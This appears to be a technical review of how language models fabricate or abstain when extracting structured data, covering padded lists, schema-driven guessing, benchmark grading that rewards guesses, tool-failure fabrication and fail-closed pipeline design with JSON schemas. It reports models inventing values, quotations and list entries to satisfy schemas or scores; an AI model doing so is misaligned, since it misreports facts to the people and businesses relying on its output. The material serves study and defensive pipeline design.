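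The test shows that a small model may not use an escape value even when one is available. All five models fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the enforced schema did not cause the fabrication. Usman takes this pattern as a sign that the models decline to use the escape value where it would mean giving up an answer, but the data don't require that interpretation.

Constrained decoding can also make a model abstain less than it would by itself. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) tested this on a related task, in which a model reads a request and picks one of ten software tools or answers "None" if none fits. Choosing a tool name resembles filling in a field with a closed list of values. The prompt always offered "None", and the enforced list included it. Lee ran three small Qwen3 models on 200 requests that had a suitable tool and 200 that had none, in English and in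 Korean.

With the smallest model in English, the share of correct "None" answers fell from 65.0% under free decoding to 35.5% under constrained decoding. Four of the six combinations of model and language showed a clear drop, and none showed a clear gain. But the models picked the right tool more often under the constraint when there was one. So the constraint made them more likely to name a tool, which helped on half of the requests and hurt on the other half.

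Part of the change came from cutting the answer short. Constrained decoding controls where the output ends as well as which tokens it may contain, so Lee separated the two effects with a third condition that only stopped the model after its first line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered correct abstention by 20.0 points and the list of allowed names raised it by 19.5, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have found almost no effect. Of the 698 abstentions Lee examined that the constraint turned from wrong to right, 545 had contained no readable answer before. The constraint had mostly repaired the format of the output, and Lee found no sign that it had improved the decision.

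In an exploratory analysis, Lee compared each item's loss with the amount of probability that the mask removed. The amount made no difference below about 48%, but strongly predicted the loss above that. The imagined due date, with 70% of the probability on a forbidden explanation, would fall in the range where the mask does harm. However, these models have at most 4 billion parameters, and the largest lost only 8.8 points in English and none in Korean.

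### Lists with a minimum length

*PhantomFill* used inputs that contained no answer at all, but real documents more often contain some of what the schema asks for. Barali and Paudel studied that situation in *Padding to k* in October 2026. A JSON schema can set a minimum number of entries for a list, and they asked what happens when the document contains fewer. They registered their main tests before the full run.

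The study used 558 documents from nine existing collections, including emails, receipts, job advertisements, clinical case reports and meeting transcripts. Each document contained zero to six items of the requested kind, according to answer lists that the two authors had checked. Eight open-weight models from five families extracted the items under several conditions, with a minimum of one, three or five entries. One receipt listed a single purchase, an almond and chocolate cream cheese. When the minimum was three, Qwen3.5-9B returned the cheese, "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL".

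When a document had fewer items than the minimum being tested, the models returned too many entries in 34.5% of cases even with no minimum in the schema. The share rose to 55.4% when the schema stated the minimum but the software did not enforce it. The average list grew by 0.62 entries. Six of the eight models clearly lengthened their lists. The exceptions were the two smallest, one of which often produced no readable list.

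Two comparisons suggest that the minimum causes the padding. The minimum did not lengthen lists for documents that already held enough items. When a model had returned exactly the right number of entries with no number stated, adding a minimum led it to pad 35.2% of its lists, compared with 5.0% for a maximum of the same size.

Most of the surplus entries were real text of the wrong kind, such as the subtotal. An automatic matcher put 62.9% in this group and classed 29.5% as invented. The authors' own labels suggest a lower share of inventions, around 23%. Nearly half the surplus entries would pass a check that the text occurs in the document. Under the definitions used for the clinic's invoice, a subtotal listed as a purchase is still a fabrication because the receipt doesn't support it as a purchase, but a simple text search won't catch it.

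When an email contains only one request, an answer cannot satisfy both "list all the requests" and "at least three". Barali and Paudel had to decide which a correct answer should follow, and they chose the instruction to list the requests over the schema's minimum. A developer writes the schema once, before seeing any document, and padding a correct short list to fit it makes the data wrong. The models were told to return at least three items, but if meeting that minimum were enough, any filler would be a correct answer, including "Thanks, Alan", which one model listed as a request.

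The paper also tests the usual remedies. Both columns of the table show percentages for minimums (or other stated numbers) of three and five, and the second column depends on the automatic matcher.

| Condition | Lists with too many entries | True items left out |
|---|---|---|
| No number stated | 34.5 | 17.0 |
| "Up to" a number, in the instruction | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| Maximum shown in the schema | 35.7 | 20.9 |
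| Minimum shown in the schema | 55.4 | 18.2 |
| Minimum shown, with a line saying to list fewer if there are fewer | 31.0 | 24.3 |
| Minimum enforced by the decoder | 90.1 | 8.6 |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0 | 13.6 |

When the prompt told models to list what was available if there were fewer items than the stated number, the padding effect disappeared on average, but the models missed more of the true items. The instruction also failed for some larger models, such as Qwen3.5-27B, which still listed more entries than it did when the prompt stated no number.

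Allowing "N/A" under an enforced minimum reduced the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. This is a better result than *PhantomFill* suggests for open models, and the difference seems to depend on the model. The two smallest Qwen models still padded more than 80% of their lists, while Gemma 4 31B padded 29.9% and Ministral 3 14B padded 24.3%. However, Ministral also left out 29.4% of the true items, about three times as many as without the "N/A" option.

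The most harmful remedy was an automatic retry. Many software libraries check a reply against the schema and, if it fails, return it to the model with an error message. When a document holds one item and the minimum is three, a truthful list of one fails the check, and the model gets an error for having too few items. Barali and Paudel retried once for every reply that fell short of a shown minimum. Among the retried replies from Qwen3.5-9B, the share with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. For Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, it went from 14.0% to 78.3%, and it rose in all five runs. The retry, which developers add to catch errors, was replacing correct answers with wrong ones. Barali and Paudel did not test a retry message that also allows a shorter list.

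Schemas rarely require a minimum of three or five entries in a list. Among 9,542 published schemas, 7.7% required at least one entry in some list of strings or objects, and only 0.3% required two or more. A minimum of one does harm only when the document has nothing to list. On the 105 documents with nothing to list, the models returned at least one entry in 34.9% of cases when no minimum was stated, 42.3% when they were shown a minimum of one, and 82.4% when the decoder enforced it. Allowing "N/A" lowered that rate to 30.0%.

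The study covers several models newer than those in *PhantomFill*. Beyond the eight main models, Barali and Paudel ran six on commercial hosting services, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and all six lengthened their lists when shown a minimum length. They tested no closed models, which handle much of the extraction that companies pay for. Closed models may pad less, since GPT-5.5 put invented complaints into only 3 of 20 lists in *PhantomFill*. Each list item in Barali and Paudel's study was also a single string. Padding a list of invoice lines would require inventing a quantity and a price for each extra row, and the study doesn't show whether models would do that as readily.

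### Scores that reward a guess

None of these experiments explains why models guess instead of leaving a field blank. The best-known account is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. They argue that developers tune models to do well on tests, and that most tests reward guessing.

Benchmarks can reward guessing, as the July ExtractBench does when a total is smudged. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above one with the same knowledge that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores answers from 1 to 10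 and could give some credit for "I don't know".

Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with a probability *p* of being right then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a target of 90% the deduction is 9 points. For 75% the formula gives 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), which is the same penalty that set the threshold for the clinic's smudged total at 75%. Stating the target openly matters to their proposal, since a model can then adjust to each question and need not settle on one fixed level of caution.

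The paper's second argument concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage. This argument matters less for extraction, where the document is supposed to supply the facts. The argument about grading applies more directly. Kalai and colleagues note that it also applies to models that can search for information, because when the search finds nothing, a model still scores better by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know. An extractor is in the same position when an invoice has no due date.

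Their proof concerns the best strategy for a test, not how far real models have learned it. Experiments that change the reward provide better evidence of that. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B received full marks in training for a right answer or for saying explicitly that it was uncertain, and nothing for a wrong answer. The model had rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Coverage therefore fell to about 45%, and selective risk fell from about 78% to 60%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports fewer wrong answers after a moderate reward for "I don't know", particularly in larger models.

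So the reward affects behaviour, at least for questions answered from memory, but doesn't completely determine it. Under its reward rule, Qwen3-8B could have earned full marks by declining every question, yet it answered almost half of them.

Human ratings are another source of pressure besides test scores. Developers commonly train models on them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model can learn this preference from the ratings.

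### What reasoning training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the models of that time, those trained to reason at length before answering were less reliable at noticing missing information. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some of the questions were ordinary mathematics or science problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary facts, so they are fairly similar to a form with a missing entry.

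In one comparison, two reasoning models abstained when they should have 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from, although they were better at solving answerable problems. Letting one of them reason at greater length raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning text often expressed doubt but still led to a definite answer, sometimes with made-up values for the deleted facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

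This fits the grading argument, because reasoning training typically rewards a model for reaching an answer that a program can verify, and a problem without an answer offers nothing to reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest this explanation as a hypothesis. They also followed an open model through its training stages. Most kinds of abstention improved during the early stages, but abstention on questions with missing context, the kind closest to a blank field, got worse.

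All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their answers were judged by a language model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Barali and Paudel provide a small update. When Qwen3.5-9B was shown a minimum number of items, it padded 43% to 47% of its lists with reasoning off and 81% to 83% with reasoning on. A phrase search found that the reasoning had mentioned the shortage of items in almost nine out of ten of the lists padded with reasoning on. Reasoning also increased padding in Kimi K3, but it did not make Gemma 4 31B's lists longer. The effect of reasoning on abstention therefore seems to vary with how a developer trains the model, and the 24% figure should not be applied to current models in general.

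In *AbstentionBench*, a plain instruction describing when a model should not answer did make both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in needless abstention. Those models were answering in free text, where Usman's instruction had also worked.

### Differences that these accounts do not explain

The grading argument explains a general tendency to guess, but not why GPT-5.5's behaviour changed when the fields became required. In prose, the model admitted the lack of evidence in 39 of 40 trials. Usman proposes that developers train models to treat the format as a hard rule and abstention as a preference, so they follow the format when the two conflict. This is plausible, given that vendors advertise perfect adherence to a schema, but it is an inference from behaviour, since *PhantomFill* contains no information about how any of the companies trained their models.

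Neither account predicts the order of the Claude models. Haiku, the smallest, refused every time, Sonnet, which is larger, nearly always complied, and Opus, the largest, mostly refused. Size can't explain that pattern, and pressure from public benchmarks can't either, because it is the same for all three. Usman attributes the difference to training choices, which may be right but explains little until someone identifies the choices. Haiku's refusals also can't come from a general habit of admitting ignorance, because it invented a public reaction in more than half of its prose answers. Perhaps a schema that it could not fill in honestly made the missing evidence more obvious than an open question did, but nobody seems to have tested that.

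Sonnet's results are the hardest to reconcile. It described imaginary crowds in 90% of trials with required fields but never made up anything about a customer. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage inventing statements by an individual but not claims about a crowd. But the ticket schema also asked for a word-for-word quotation, which makes an invention more blatant, and the test can't separate the two explanations. A company that tested Sonnet only on support tickets would have found no fabrications.

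## How should a pipeline record a blank, a refusal and a technical failure?

Models handle missing values so differently that the dental clinic can't rely on its model to flag a schema with no option for marking a value as missing. The schema has to include that option. The clinic's own software also has to record failures that the model can't report, such as a call that timed out or a page that the model never received.

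### Two schemas for one due date

The first schema, written in the JSON Schema notation that OpenAI and Anthropic both accept, allows only a date:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "due_date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
  },
  "required": ["due_date"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

If the software enforces this schema, every complete answer contains a date, and for invoice 2291 it might be 2 April 2026. Allowing null would let the model leave the date out, but the clinic still wouldn't know whether the invoice gave no date or the scan was unreadable. The second schema therefore asks for a status, a reason and an evidence span, the exact passage that supports the answer:

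```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "due_date": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "evidence": {
              "type": "array",
              "items": { "$ref": "#/$defs/span" },
              "minItems": 1
            },
            "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["found"] },
            "value": { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
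          },
          "required": ["evidence", "status", "value"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "evidence": {
              "type": "array",
              "items": { "$ref": "#/$defs/span" }
            },
            "status": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["absent", "illegible", "conflicting", "not_processed"]
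            },
            "reason": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["no_date_given", "terms_elsewhere", "unreadable_text",
                       "several_dates", "output_cut_off", "invalid_output",
                       "timeout", "provider_refusal", "page_unread",
                       "lookup_failed"]
            },
            "value": { "type": "null" }
          },
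          "required": ["evidence", "status", "reason", "value"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["due_date"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "$defs": {
    "span": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "page": { "type": "integer" },
        "text": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["page", "text"],
      "additionalProperties": false
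    }
  }
}
```

For invoice 2291, a correct record would be:

```json
{
  "due_date": {
    "evidence": [{ "page": 1, "text": "payment terms as agreed" }],
    "status": "absent",
    "reason": "terms_elsewhere",
    "value": null
  }
}
```

The keyword "anyOf" lets the model choose between two forms. A record can include a date only if it also has the status "found" and at least one quoted passage, so it can't combine "absent" with a date. Both companies' software writes required keys in the order in which the schema lists them, so the model has to write the evidence before the status. If it leaves the evidence list empty, only the second form still fits. None of the experiments on escape values tested whether this order reduces fabrication. The model can also still quote a passage unrelated to the due date.

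| Status | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| found | The document gives one value | The passage that states it |
| absent | The pipeline read every page and found no value | The closest relevant passage, if there is one |
| illegible | The document has a value that the pipeline can't read | The page and the readable part |
| conflicting | The document gives several values and nothing settles which applies | Every competing passage |
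| not_processed | The pipeline did not finish its work | None |

An invoice that prints "due 2 April" at the top and "net 14 days" in the footer has two due dates, 2 April and 17 March. Choosing either would be a guess, so the record keeps both passages and no value. The clinic's software sets "not_processed" itself and omits this status and its reasons from the schema it sends to the model. A model couldn't record its own timeout, and if the status were available, it might return it to avoid a difficult extraction.

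Vendor limits complicate this design for large schemas. OpenAI requires every field to be present and suggests allowing null to make a field optional. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* page lists a limit of 16 fields with alternative types per request, and the due date here is one such field. The clinic's five fields fit, but the 369-field schema for financial reports would need 24 requests. A designer could instead give each field a status and a plain text value, then use ordinary code to check that the two agree.

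### Nothing to report, or nothing recorded

Microsoft engineers encountered the ambiguity of empty fields while building a system that turns industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew. *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) reports that every output of the first version was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. The engineers then used ordinary software to copy facts such as timestamps from the log and asked the model only for judgments, which raised the share of complete summaries to 47%.

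In every remaining failure, the operator had logged no system conditions. An empty section could mean either a quiet shift or a bug. The engineers changed the software to record what it had checked, even when it found nothing, and to state that it had found nothing. The share of complete summaries eventually reached 100%.

That result comes from 15 synthetic logs, and the test counted a section as complete if it had content, so adding these entries was bound to raise the score. If the model overlooked a follow-up task, the entry would still show that there was none. A due date marked "absent" can be wrong in the same way, so the clinic should include fields marked "absent" when it checks a sample of its records.

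### What the pipeline can detect

Some failures come with a label from the provider:

| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Output reaches the length limit | "length", or "incomplete" with the reason "max_output_tokens", depending on the interface | "max_tokens" |
| Model refuses on safety grounds | A separate refusal entry | "refusal" |
| Content filter interrupts the output | "content_filter" | Not listed |

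A length-limit label is easy to act on, but only if the pipeline checks it before doing anything else. If the model stops after listing forty of sixty invoice lines, software that repairs broken JSON can close the open brackets and return a valid list that is missing twenty lines. The fail-closed response is to discard the whole output and repeat the call with a higher limit, as Anthropic recommends. A model that reasons at length can reach its limit before it writes any visible answer, so an empty reply with this label doesn't mean the invoice was blank.

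Constrained decoding prevents most invalid JSON. Without it, software can safely delete a stray comma, because this changes no value, but adding a missing bracket or field would hide the omission. Anthropic warns that a value from a closed list may come back with different capitalization and no error. If the clinic's code treated every status except "absent" as success, it would count "Absent" as success. The code would be safer if it accepted only "found" and held everything else, following Saltzer and Schroeder's permission principle.

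After a timeout, the pipeline can retry a call that only reads a document, up to a fixed number of attempts. If they all time out, it can record "not_processed" with the reason "timeout". A call that changes something, such as a payment, may have worked even though the reply never arrived, so repeating it could pay the supplier twice.

When Anthropic refuses a request, it sends the refusal with HTTP status 200, the standard code for a successful request, and the text may not fit the schema. A pipeline that checks only the HTTP status would process the refusal as if it were a successful response. The pipeline should record it as "not_processed".

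The pipeline's own refusal of a delivery note filed among the invoices is different, because it is a finding about the document. The pipeline should record it in a status for the whole document, which the model should fill in before any field. OpenAI warns that its models always try to follow the schema and may fabricate values when the input is unrelated to it, so a delivery note could come back with an invented total.

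The model can't label a page it never received, so the software has to compare the number of pages in the file with the number it sent, and allow "absent" only if they match. If page 3 wasn't sent and the due date isn't on page 1 or 2, the software records the date's status as "not_processed" and the reason as "page_unread".

### Lookups that fail without an error

The clinic could let its pipeline search a database of supplier agreements for the missing payment terms. This adds a source of failure, because the database may return an empty or outdated record and still report success.

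In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions whose answers, such as an account balance, existed only in simulated internal systems, and made every lookup fail. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's reply couldn't support or a false reason for declining. With an ordinary prompt telling the model to rely on the tool, no answers were dishonest when the reply reported an error. When the reply claimed success, 8.1% of answers were dishonest for empty results, 18.6% for outdated ones and 45.3% when "[REDACTED]" replaced the value.

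Adding a short instruction to begin with a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" lowered the overall fabrication rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the result, without naming a way to report failure, lowered the rate only to 6.5%. Answers marked "FAILED" were almost always honest, but nearly half of those without the line contained a fabrication, so a pipeline should treat a missing line as a failure. The status line was tested on only one model, from 2025, and a related model graded the answers.

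Real services also fail in this way. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately altered requests to the APIs of commercial services from 27 vendors. One service found 28,417 people for the job level "vp" at companies of a certain size, but none for "vice_president". Both replies had HTTP status 200. When the researchers wrote the company size in the wrong format, the service ignored that condition and returned 160,884 people.

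When the vendor had written the allowed values into a machine-readable schema, all 111 altered requests produced an error. When the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 failed silently. Twelve models then used some of these services for ordinary tasks. They detected the silent failure in 12% of cases and told the user that nothing existed in 41%. All the researchers work for Monid, whose service gave them access to the vendors, but they published the records of individual calls for others to check.

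An empty search result doesn't prove that the clinic's supplier has no agreement, since the supplier's name may have been in the wrong format. The lookup software should turn empty, outdated and unverifiable replies into explicit errors before passing them to the model. Sethi and colleagues expect this to reduce dishonest answers but have not tested it.

### Advice to the model and enforcement by the software

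A pipeline that detects a bad result can either warn the model or withhold the result. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) compared the two in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They asked seven openly available models how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The models had to query an API that returned only a count. The researchers had built faults into the API, such as ignoring one of the conditions.

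The fault can't be detected from a single wrong count, so the surrounding software sent extra queries. The number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't must equal the total without that condition. If the clinic has 120 unpaid invoices and 15 are from one supplier, the other suppliers must account for 105. An API that ignores the supplier condition returns 120 for both queries, which adds up to 240 instead of 120.

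| Safeguard | Wrong answers under faults (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0 |
| A second model judges the count without the extra queries and advises | 71.7 |
| The same judge, with power to block the count | 70.8 |
| The judge sees the extra queries and advises | 71.2 |
| The judge sees the extra queries and can block the count | 6.1 |
| The software warns the model | 70.1 |
| The software warns, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2 |
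| The software withholds the count | 1.7 |

The judge made little difference unless it had both the evidence and the power to block. When it had only the evidence, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the models still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. Permission to abstain helped a great deal on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. With enforcement, that share was at most 4% for every model.

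Newer models also needed a safeguard. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulty runs without one, in 11.3% with a warning, and in none when the software withheld the count. Its two sister models gave wrong counts in more than half of faulty runs even with a warning. Outsiders can't verify these figures because the company where the researchers ran the three models does not release the logs.

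Enforcement prevents wrong answers mostly by withholding answers. On tasks with faults, it reduced the share of correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, while accuracy on tasks without faults stayed at 84.9%. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, coverage (the share of tasks answered) would fall from 90% to 67%, and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong) would fall from 24.6% to 3.3%. The check also misses faults that keep the sums consistent. On six new fault types that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, 24.5% of answers were wrong with enforcement, compared with 61.1% without it.

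The study tested counts from APIs, so its percentages do not apply to invoices. But the same choice arises when a source check fails to find 2 April on the clinic's invoice. The software can remove the date, which the study's results favour, or tell the model that the date looks doubtful and ask again.

### Repairs that let a guess through

Programmers often add repairs to keep a pipeline running, and many of these repairs fail open. The simplest is a default value. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark for extracting data from images, gives models a prompt with rules for required fields they can't fill. The model should use the schema's default if there is one, and otherwise the first value in a closed list. If the schema has neither, a number becomes 0, a yes-or-no field becomes false, text becomes "#" and a date becomes 1 January 1970.

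These rules make sense within the benchmark because its answer key uses them too, but in the clinic's accounts they would create false records. A due date in 1970 is obviously wrong, but a total of 0 or a "false" for "credit note" looks like information from the invoice. If a payment-status field lists "paid" before "unpaid", an invoice that gives no status is recorded as paid only because of the order in which the programmer typed the options. The prompt also includes an instruction never to hallucinate values, but nothing in the output distinguishes these placeholders from values taken from the invoice.

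For schemas that are too complex to process, Anthropic suggests that if a field always has a reasonable default, developers make it required and have the model supply that default. This is fine for a setting such as the number of search results per page, but no default due date is reasonable for every supplier.

Retrying until the output is valid also selects for guesses. Suppose that a schema allows only a date, without enforcing it, and that the model honestly breaks the format with probability *h* on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it produces a guessed date within *k* attempts is

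1 − *h*^*k*.

If a model is honest 90% of the time, the chance of at least one dishonest answer is 10% on one attempt but 41% within five. An error message that asks for a valid date can raise that chance, as happened with minimum list lengths. Retries are safer after a timeout or a cut-off output, because the pipeline isn't rejecting an honest answer. They still don't help when the source keeps returning the same wrong result. In the study by Dip and colleagues, sending every call twice left 74.4% of answers wrong. On a separate set of tasks, sending calls twice repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

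A pipeline can also switch to another model when the first one fails. An older version of Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* suggests trying Claude Sonnet 4 if newer models often refuse on safety grounds. Switching makes sense when a provider is down, but after a refusal it may only find a model that guesses. In Usman's test with required fields, a pipeline that fell back from Claude Haiku to Claude Sonnet would have turned most of Haiku's refusals into fabrications. The second model's answer should therefore go through the same checks, and the record should name the model that produced it.

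Sample data left over from testing is a less obvious danger. A programmer may write code that returns a made-up invoice whenever the model is unavailable, so that they can keep working on the rest of the program. If that code stays in the finished pipeline, an outage fills the database with complete, correctly formatted invoices that nobody sent. The finished program should have no access to sample records. Counting repeated values, which would have stopped the Veterans Affairs run, would also catch any sample records that got through.

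### How far a failure should spread

A failure should stop only the steps that depend on the missing information. The clinic can post invoice 2291 without a due date because its supplier, number, invoice date and total are still correct. It cannot schedule the payment until someone finds the due date.

Calculated values need stricter treatment, because a missing input disappears once the software adds up the rest. Suppose the clinic has three invoices in a month, for €1,840, €620 and an amount that nobody can read. The standard SUM function in databases skips nulls and returns €2,460, which looks like a complete total. The pipeline should leave the monthly total blank or label the figure as covering two of three invoices. A partial total can still be enough for some decisions. If spending above €2,000 needs a manager's approval, the clinic needs approval whatever the missing amount is, as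 long as the third invoice isn't a credit note.

The pipeline should stop processing the whole document when a failure casts doubt on every field, as when a delivery note is in the invoice tray or the output breaks off in the middle. An unread page is often a reason to stop too, since it could contain an amendment that replaces figures on earlier pages. So is an illegible supplier name, even if the other fields are readable, because the clinic wouldn't know whom to pay or whose agreement to consult.

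Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose a similar rule for AI agents, which are models that call software tools repeatedly until they consider a task finished. In their design, each stage has its own checker, and after a rejection the system repeats only the stage that caused the problem. If the retries run out, the system stops and names the stage that failed, and results that have already passed a check remain usable. They have built only part of this design, and that part does not preserve accepted results. In a pilot with a small model, two versions without checks answered none of ten questions and ran until an outside limit stopped them. A version with checks answered eight and declined the other two. Because the pilot used only five different questions, it gives some evidence that such a system can stop for a stated reason, but little about its accuracy.

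Some failures are visible only across many documents. If the share of invoices with an absent due date jumps from 5% to 60% overnight, the pipeline should stop posting until someone has checked the scanner and the schema, because the clinic's suppliers probably didn't all change their forms at once.

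## Can checking each value against the source catch fabrications?

The clinic's schema accepts a due date only with a quoted passage, but the model can invent the passage as well as the date. Ordinary software therefore has to search the document for the passage, and the pipeline accepts the value only if the search succeeds. If the model returns 2 April 2026 for invoice 2291 and quotes "due 2 April 2026", but those words aren't in the invoice, the software records the field as "not_processed", because a failed search doesn't show that the invoice lacks a due date.

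The model could instead quote "payment terms as agreed", which is on the invoice but gives no date. A search finds this passage, so the invented date passes unless the pipeline also checks whether the passage supports it. Unlike searching for text, judging support is unreliable and takes a lot of work. Most errors that survive a source check are values whose quoted passage exists but doesn't support them.

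### How SafePassage checks a quotation

In *SafePassage* (2025), Barrow, Patel and colleagues at the company Pattern Data describe a pipeline they built to handle the two checks separately. They tested it on Canadian refugee decisions, using nine models of that time to extract dates, judges, places and types of hearing.

In the first step, the model returns each value together with its context, a snippet that it copies from the document. The second step looks for that snippet. An exact search would reject too much, because models tidy up what they copy. They correct recognition errors and spelling, drop words, and in one case turned the English word "chambers" into the French "chambres". The most accurate copier, OpenAI's o4-mini, changed about 5% of its snippets and Llama 4 Scout changed 42%. SafePassage therefore uses an alignment algorithm, which finds the stretch of the document that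 most resembles the snippet. If that alignment is *L* characters long and *M* of them match, the score is

*s* = *M* / *L*,

and the pipeline discards the value if *s* is below 0.6. In the paper's illustration 31 of 35 characters match, which gives 0.886.

This tolerance works better for words than for amounts. "Total €1,840.00" and "Total €1,340.00" share 14 of their 15 characters and score 0.93. The alignment also allows omissions. One snippet went straight from the hearing date label to 24 July 2012, leaving out another date between them. On an invoice with two due dates, such an omission would hide the conflict.

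Some systems use stricter matching rules. *VERITYGATE* (2026), a set of checks for text that models write about structured data, requires an exact match for every number. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extracts test conditions from Chinese laboratory records and accepts a gap in the quoted text only where the model marks it with an ellipsis. Every fragment must then appear in the source word for word and in the right order.

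SafePassage handles these cases in its third step, where a scorer compares the value with the document's own words, not the model's copy of them. The software turns the value into a short statement such as "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17", and the scorer estimates whether it follows from the passage "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012". This step is also meant to catch passages that the model copied correctly but that don't support the value. For example, one model gave "refugee protection division" as evidence for the place "Canada". Barrow and colleagues compared several scorers on hand-labelled values.

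| Scorer | Unsupported values it flagged (%) | Flags that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, a small model for judging inferences, as supplied | 21.0 | 31.9 |
| HHEM 2.1, a general hallucination detector | 23.5 | 80.0 |
| DeBERTaV3, trained on 500 human labels | 72.4 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2 | 87.8 |
| DeBERTaV3, trained on GPT-4.1's labels and then on 500 human labels | 85.7 | 92.8 |

The paper's main claim, that the pipeline reduces hallucinations by up to 85%, is based on the last row. It applies to one kind of document and to a scorer trained on examples of the same fields. The two small models without this training missed more than three quarters of the unsupported values, so a clinic that downloaded one could not expect similar results on invoices. However, labelling 500 examples took about two hours, and the trained scorer costs less than a millionth of a dollar per value,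 compared with $0.002 for GPT-4.1.

About 95% of o4-mini's values had proper support, so roughly 50 in every 1,000 would lack it. If the best scorer did equally well on these, it would miss 7 of them.

### An evidence gate in medical billing

Hölter and colleagues leave less of the decision to the model. Before a model sees a bill, an ordinary program finds the version of the fee catalogue that applied on the date of treatment. It checks that the catalogue contains every code on the bill, that quantities stay within their maximum and that no two codes exclude each other. If the program can't identify exactly one version, the bill is "not evaluable" and the program never calls the model.

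For each item with a valid code, the model then receives the patient's notes and the catalogue entry, which lists the details that the notes must contain. It decides whether the notes support the item, contradict it, or lack a required detail. A rule called the evidence gate marks either of the first two verdicts as incomplete if it lacks a word-for-word quotation from the notes. The third verdict needs no quotation because a missing detail leaves nothing to quote.

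The code, not the model, decides the outcome of the whole bill. It uses the most serious finding, ranked from most to least serious as "not supported", "not evaluable", "insufficiently documented" and "supported". A bill with one contradicted item and one failed model call is therefore "not supported", because a successful call could not have changed that outcome. This prevents the model from giving an outcome that contradicts its own findings. One test bill listed the code I1, which isn't in the catalogue. When Qwen3 14B handled the whole bill in a single plain request, it noted that no rule applied to this item but still approved the bill.

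The 36 test bills contained 83 items. Each of the four models processed them with the full system, with the system without its lists of required details, and with the plain request. The evidence gate was active in both versions of the system.

| Model | Right outcomes, full system | Right outcomes, plain request | Wrongful approvals, full system | Wrongful approvals, no lists | Wrongful approvals, plain request |
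|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The full system helped MedGemma considerably and Qwen3 14B slightly, but Gemma and the smaller Qwen model agreed with the reference answers more often with the plain request. In total, the full system produced 6 wrongful approvals and the plain request produced 16, and most of that difference comes from MedGemma.

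Most of the reduction in wrongful approvals seems to have come from listing the details the notes had to contain, and the evidence gate probably contributed little. Without those lists, the system made 16 wrongful approvals in total, as many as with the plain request, even though every approved item still needed a genuine quotation. MedGemma recognised only 5 of the 14 items with missing details when it had the list, and none without it.

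Across both versions of the system, the gate changed 21 of 632 verdicts, and 19 of the 21 had been right, so the gate is hard to justify by its accuracy alone. In one case, the notes included an explicit statement that an examination had not taken place. Gemma correctly reported a contradiction but supplied no quotation, so the gate changed the verdict to "not evaluable" when it should have been "not supported". That error delays the bill without paying it, and a fail-closed system accepts errors of this kind.

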